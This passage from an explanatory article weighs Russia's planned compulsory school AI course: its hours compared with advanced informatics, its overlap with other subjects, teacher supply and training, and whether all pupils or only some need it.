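Ten million is a rough estimate based on total school enrolment. The number of exam candidates only roughly indicates how many pupils study advanced informatics, because some candidates learned the subject at the basic level and some advanced pupils never take the exam. Even so, the new course should reach many times more pupils than advanced informatics does.

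If an advanced class spent a tenth of its 272 lessons on AI, which would be generous given the exam, its pupils would get about 27 AI lessons over two years. From 2027, the compulsory AI course would give the same pupils 68 lessons over the same period.

More lessons will not make the general course deeper. A class that meets once a week, with no marks and no programming to build on, can discuss why a model makes mistakes but can't easily examine how the model works inside. The health regulator's 25-minute limit would also restrict its pupils to about 14 hours at a computer a year, a quarter of what advanced pupils get.

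The general course could still help the advanced one. Kostenko describes the introductory format as preparation for studying the field in more depth later. If tenth-graders already know what a neural network is for and have seen a chatbot invent a source, their teacher could start on data and code a few weeks sooner. This will only work if the teacher can rely on what the earlier lessons covered, which is difficult because the course is ungraded and every school teaches it differently.

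### AI in biology, technology and safety lessons

Pupils may also learn about AI in other subjects. According to РИА Новости, Kravtsov said in his speech at Innopolis that the programmes for technology (now called "labour"), biology and the course on safety and national defence include topics connected with AI. Even primary pupils learn about the technologies around them in "The World Around Us".

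As with advanced informatics, the reporting confuses existing topics with planned ones. Kravtsov spoke of topics that the programmes already contained, but the agency reported in its headline that the ministry would include them. The safety course may well get more such topics, since the ministry said in August that it planned to update the programmes for grades 8 to 11.

No list of the topics was found. In biology, for example, a class could photograph plants near the school, let an app identify them and check its answers with a printed key. This would teach some botany and show where the app fails. In technology lessons, pupils could test whether a robot's camera recognises the same part in bright and dim light. Such lessons have an advantage over a separate AI course because the teacher knows the right answer and can tell when the app or camera is wrong.

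With the safety course, the worry is instead that lessons will overlap. Online fraud and personal data are now a large part of the new AI course, but they also fit naturally in the safety course, and informatics covers information security too. A ninth-grader could hear the same advice about passwords from three teachers in one year. Some repetition does no harm, but the ministry should compare the three programmes before the textbook is printed.

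Pupils who leave after grade 9 will miss the last two years of the course. Kravtsov said that vocational colleges teach a module on using AI and offer a separate qualification in the field, so these pupils should not miss the subject altogether.

### Everyone or a few

Klimov argues that all pupils should learn at school to deal with AI confidently, safely and ethically, because children already meet it in search engines, recommendations, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners. It is hard to meet this need by expanding advanced informatics courses, since a pupil who plans to study history uses the same chatbots as a future programmer and perhaps knows less about how they fail.

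Artem Lapyshov, who teaches informatics in Balakovo, Saratov region, told Агранович that pupils learn to use neural networks very easily but often use them uncritically. He thinks the school's main task is to teach them to use the technology competently and safely. Most pupils aged 14 and 15 already seem to use neural networks, so lessons that start in grade 10 come too late for them.

Shadaev, a minister who supports the course, warned at the forum on 9 October that several countries had introduced a similar subject and some had already phased it out, because so much depends on how well teachers are prepared. He did not name the countries in the remarks that Самусенко quotes, so it is hard to check whether teacher preparation was the reason.

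Ten million pupils in classes of 25 make 400,000 classes, each with one lesson a week. At 18 lessons a week to a full post, the course would need roughly 22,000 full-time teachers, almost twice the number of vacancies Russian schools had at the start of the year. In practice, schools will mostly spread the lessons among their existing teachers, many of whom already work more than a full post.

The ministry's answer, through its press office, is the federal training course for 250,000 teachers. Spread evenly, that is about six trained teachers for each school, and each would need to take fewer than two classes a week. The number of teachers is therefore less of a problem than the content of their training. Yandex specialists wrote the training course, according to Агранович, and its main subject is using AI, not teaching about it. A geography teacher who has learned to generate worksheets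 is better prepared than one who hasn't, but has had little practice explaining to twelve-year-olds why a chatbot sounds certain when it is wrong.

The ministry has not announced who should teach the course. Class teachers usually lead "Conversations about Important Things", and if they take this course too, most pupils will learn about neural networks from someone who teaches another subject. Informatics teachers would know more, but a school with four classes in each grade would need 28 extra lessons a week from them, about one and a half posts. In a village school with one class per grade, the seven extra lessons might make it easier to recruit an informatics teacher, because they would raise the teacher's week from five lessons to twelve, much closer to a full post.

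Workload for pupils is a weaker objection because the course adds only an hour a week, without marks or, presumably, much homework. However, compulsory courses are already filling up pupils' extracurricular time. No named critic has raised this objection in the coverage of the course so far, and the ministry has not answered it.

The worry about shallow lessons is more serious. The course has 34 lessons a year, which must also cover passwords and fraud. A teacher can easily spend the time on the history of neural networks and the achievements of Russian science, which are safe to teach and easy to prepare, and pupils would then learn little more than some names. Kostenko in effect replies that the first year is meant to be introductory. That is fair for 2026/27, but it barely addresses what grade 11 will do in 2027/28.

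All pupils should get the lessons on fraud, personal data and checking a chatbot's answers, because they all need them and the lessons require no programming. These topics would not take 238 lessons. A shorter course, perhaps one year in grade 5 or 6 and another in grade 8 or 9, would need less than a third of the teaching hours and could use the best-prepared of the 250,000 teachers. The hours saved could go to clubs or to a second weekly informatics lesson for pupils who want to build something.
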